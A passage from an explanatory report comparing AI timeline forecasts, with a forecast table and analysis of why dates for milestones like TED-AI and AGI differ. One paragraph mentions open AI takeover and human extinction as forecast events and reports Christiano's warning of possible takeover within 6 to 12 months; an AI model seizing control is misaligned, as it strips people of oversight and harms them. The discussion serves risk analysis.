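| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | November 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
| September 2026 | Metaculus | AGI | February 2033 | None stated |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

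Forecasts can differ because they date different milestones or because the forecasters disagree about the same milestone. Cotra's date for parity in AI research and Greenblatt's date for parity in AI production are almost five years apart. Cotra expects about two and a half years between the two milestones, which leaves a little over two years of disagreement with Greenblatt. Greenblatt expects almost four years between them, which leaves about one year of disagreement. The difference in definitions therefore explains between half and four-fifths of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because the two forecasters disagree about how long production parity takes to follow research parity, and because Greenblatt's version of production parity includes winning wars.

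If Greenblatt interprets powerful AI correctly, he and Anthropic disagree about the same milestone. If "we expect" meant at least 50 percent, their probabilities for early 2027 were more than 40 points apart. Choosing a different definition of AGI would not have closed this gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the Automated Coder milestone together, but in April their forecasts for it were two years apart. Lifland thinks the biggest cause was that they had different intuitions about how much coding agents still needed to improve.

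Definitions don't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and the superforecasters either. Kokotajlo's milestone, TED-AI, has to match top experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's system only has to reach the 90th percentile, yet Kokotajlo's date is almost 20 years earlier. The institute's system also has to be on the market and handle every mainly non-physical occupation, but it is hard to see how that could take two decades once TED-AI existed. The superforecasters had to allow for wars, bans and slowdowns that Kokotajlo's forecast leaves out, which might explain some of the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

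Recent history supports the earlier dates on that question. Todd found that superforecasters had been the most pessimistic about AI progress, while leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Progress that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same pattern held over longer periods, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI in about two years would come true between early 2027 and early 2031. But this estimate extrapolates from only 18 months of progress, and the slowest parts of powerful AI may be those for which nobody has yet been able to check forecasts.

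People also use "timelines" for events that have little to do with matching human abilities. Mowshowitz lists several, including the first large effects in the physical world, the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, and human extinction. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential for AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Because this is a warning about a risk, Christiano could hold it and still give a much later median date for powerful AI.

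Even one person's forecasts can refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI as 2070 (made in 2018), 2050 (early 2020) and 2030 (November 2020). The 2018 forecast answered a question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, which might happen before TED-AI. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return". He clearly came to expect advanced AI much sooner, but some of the apparent 20-year change during 2020 may be because he was forecasting a different event.
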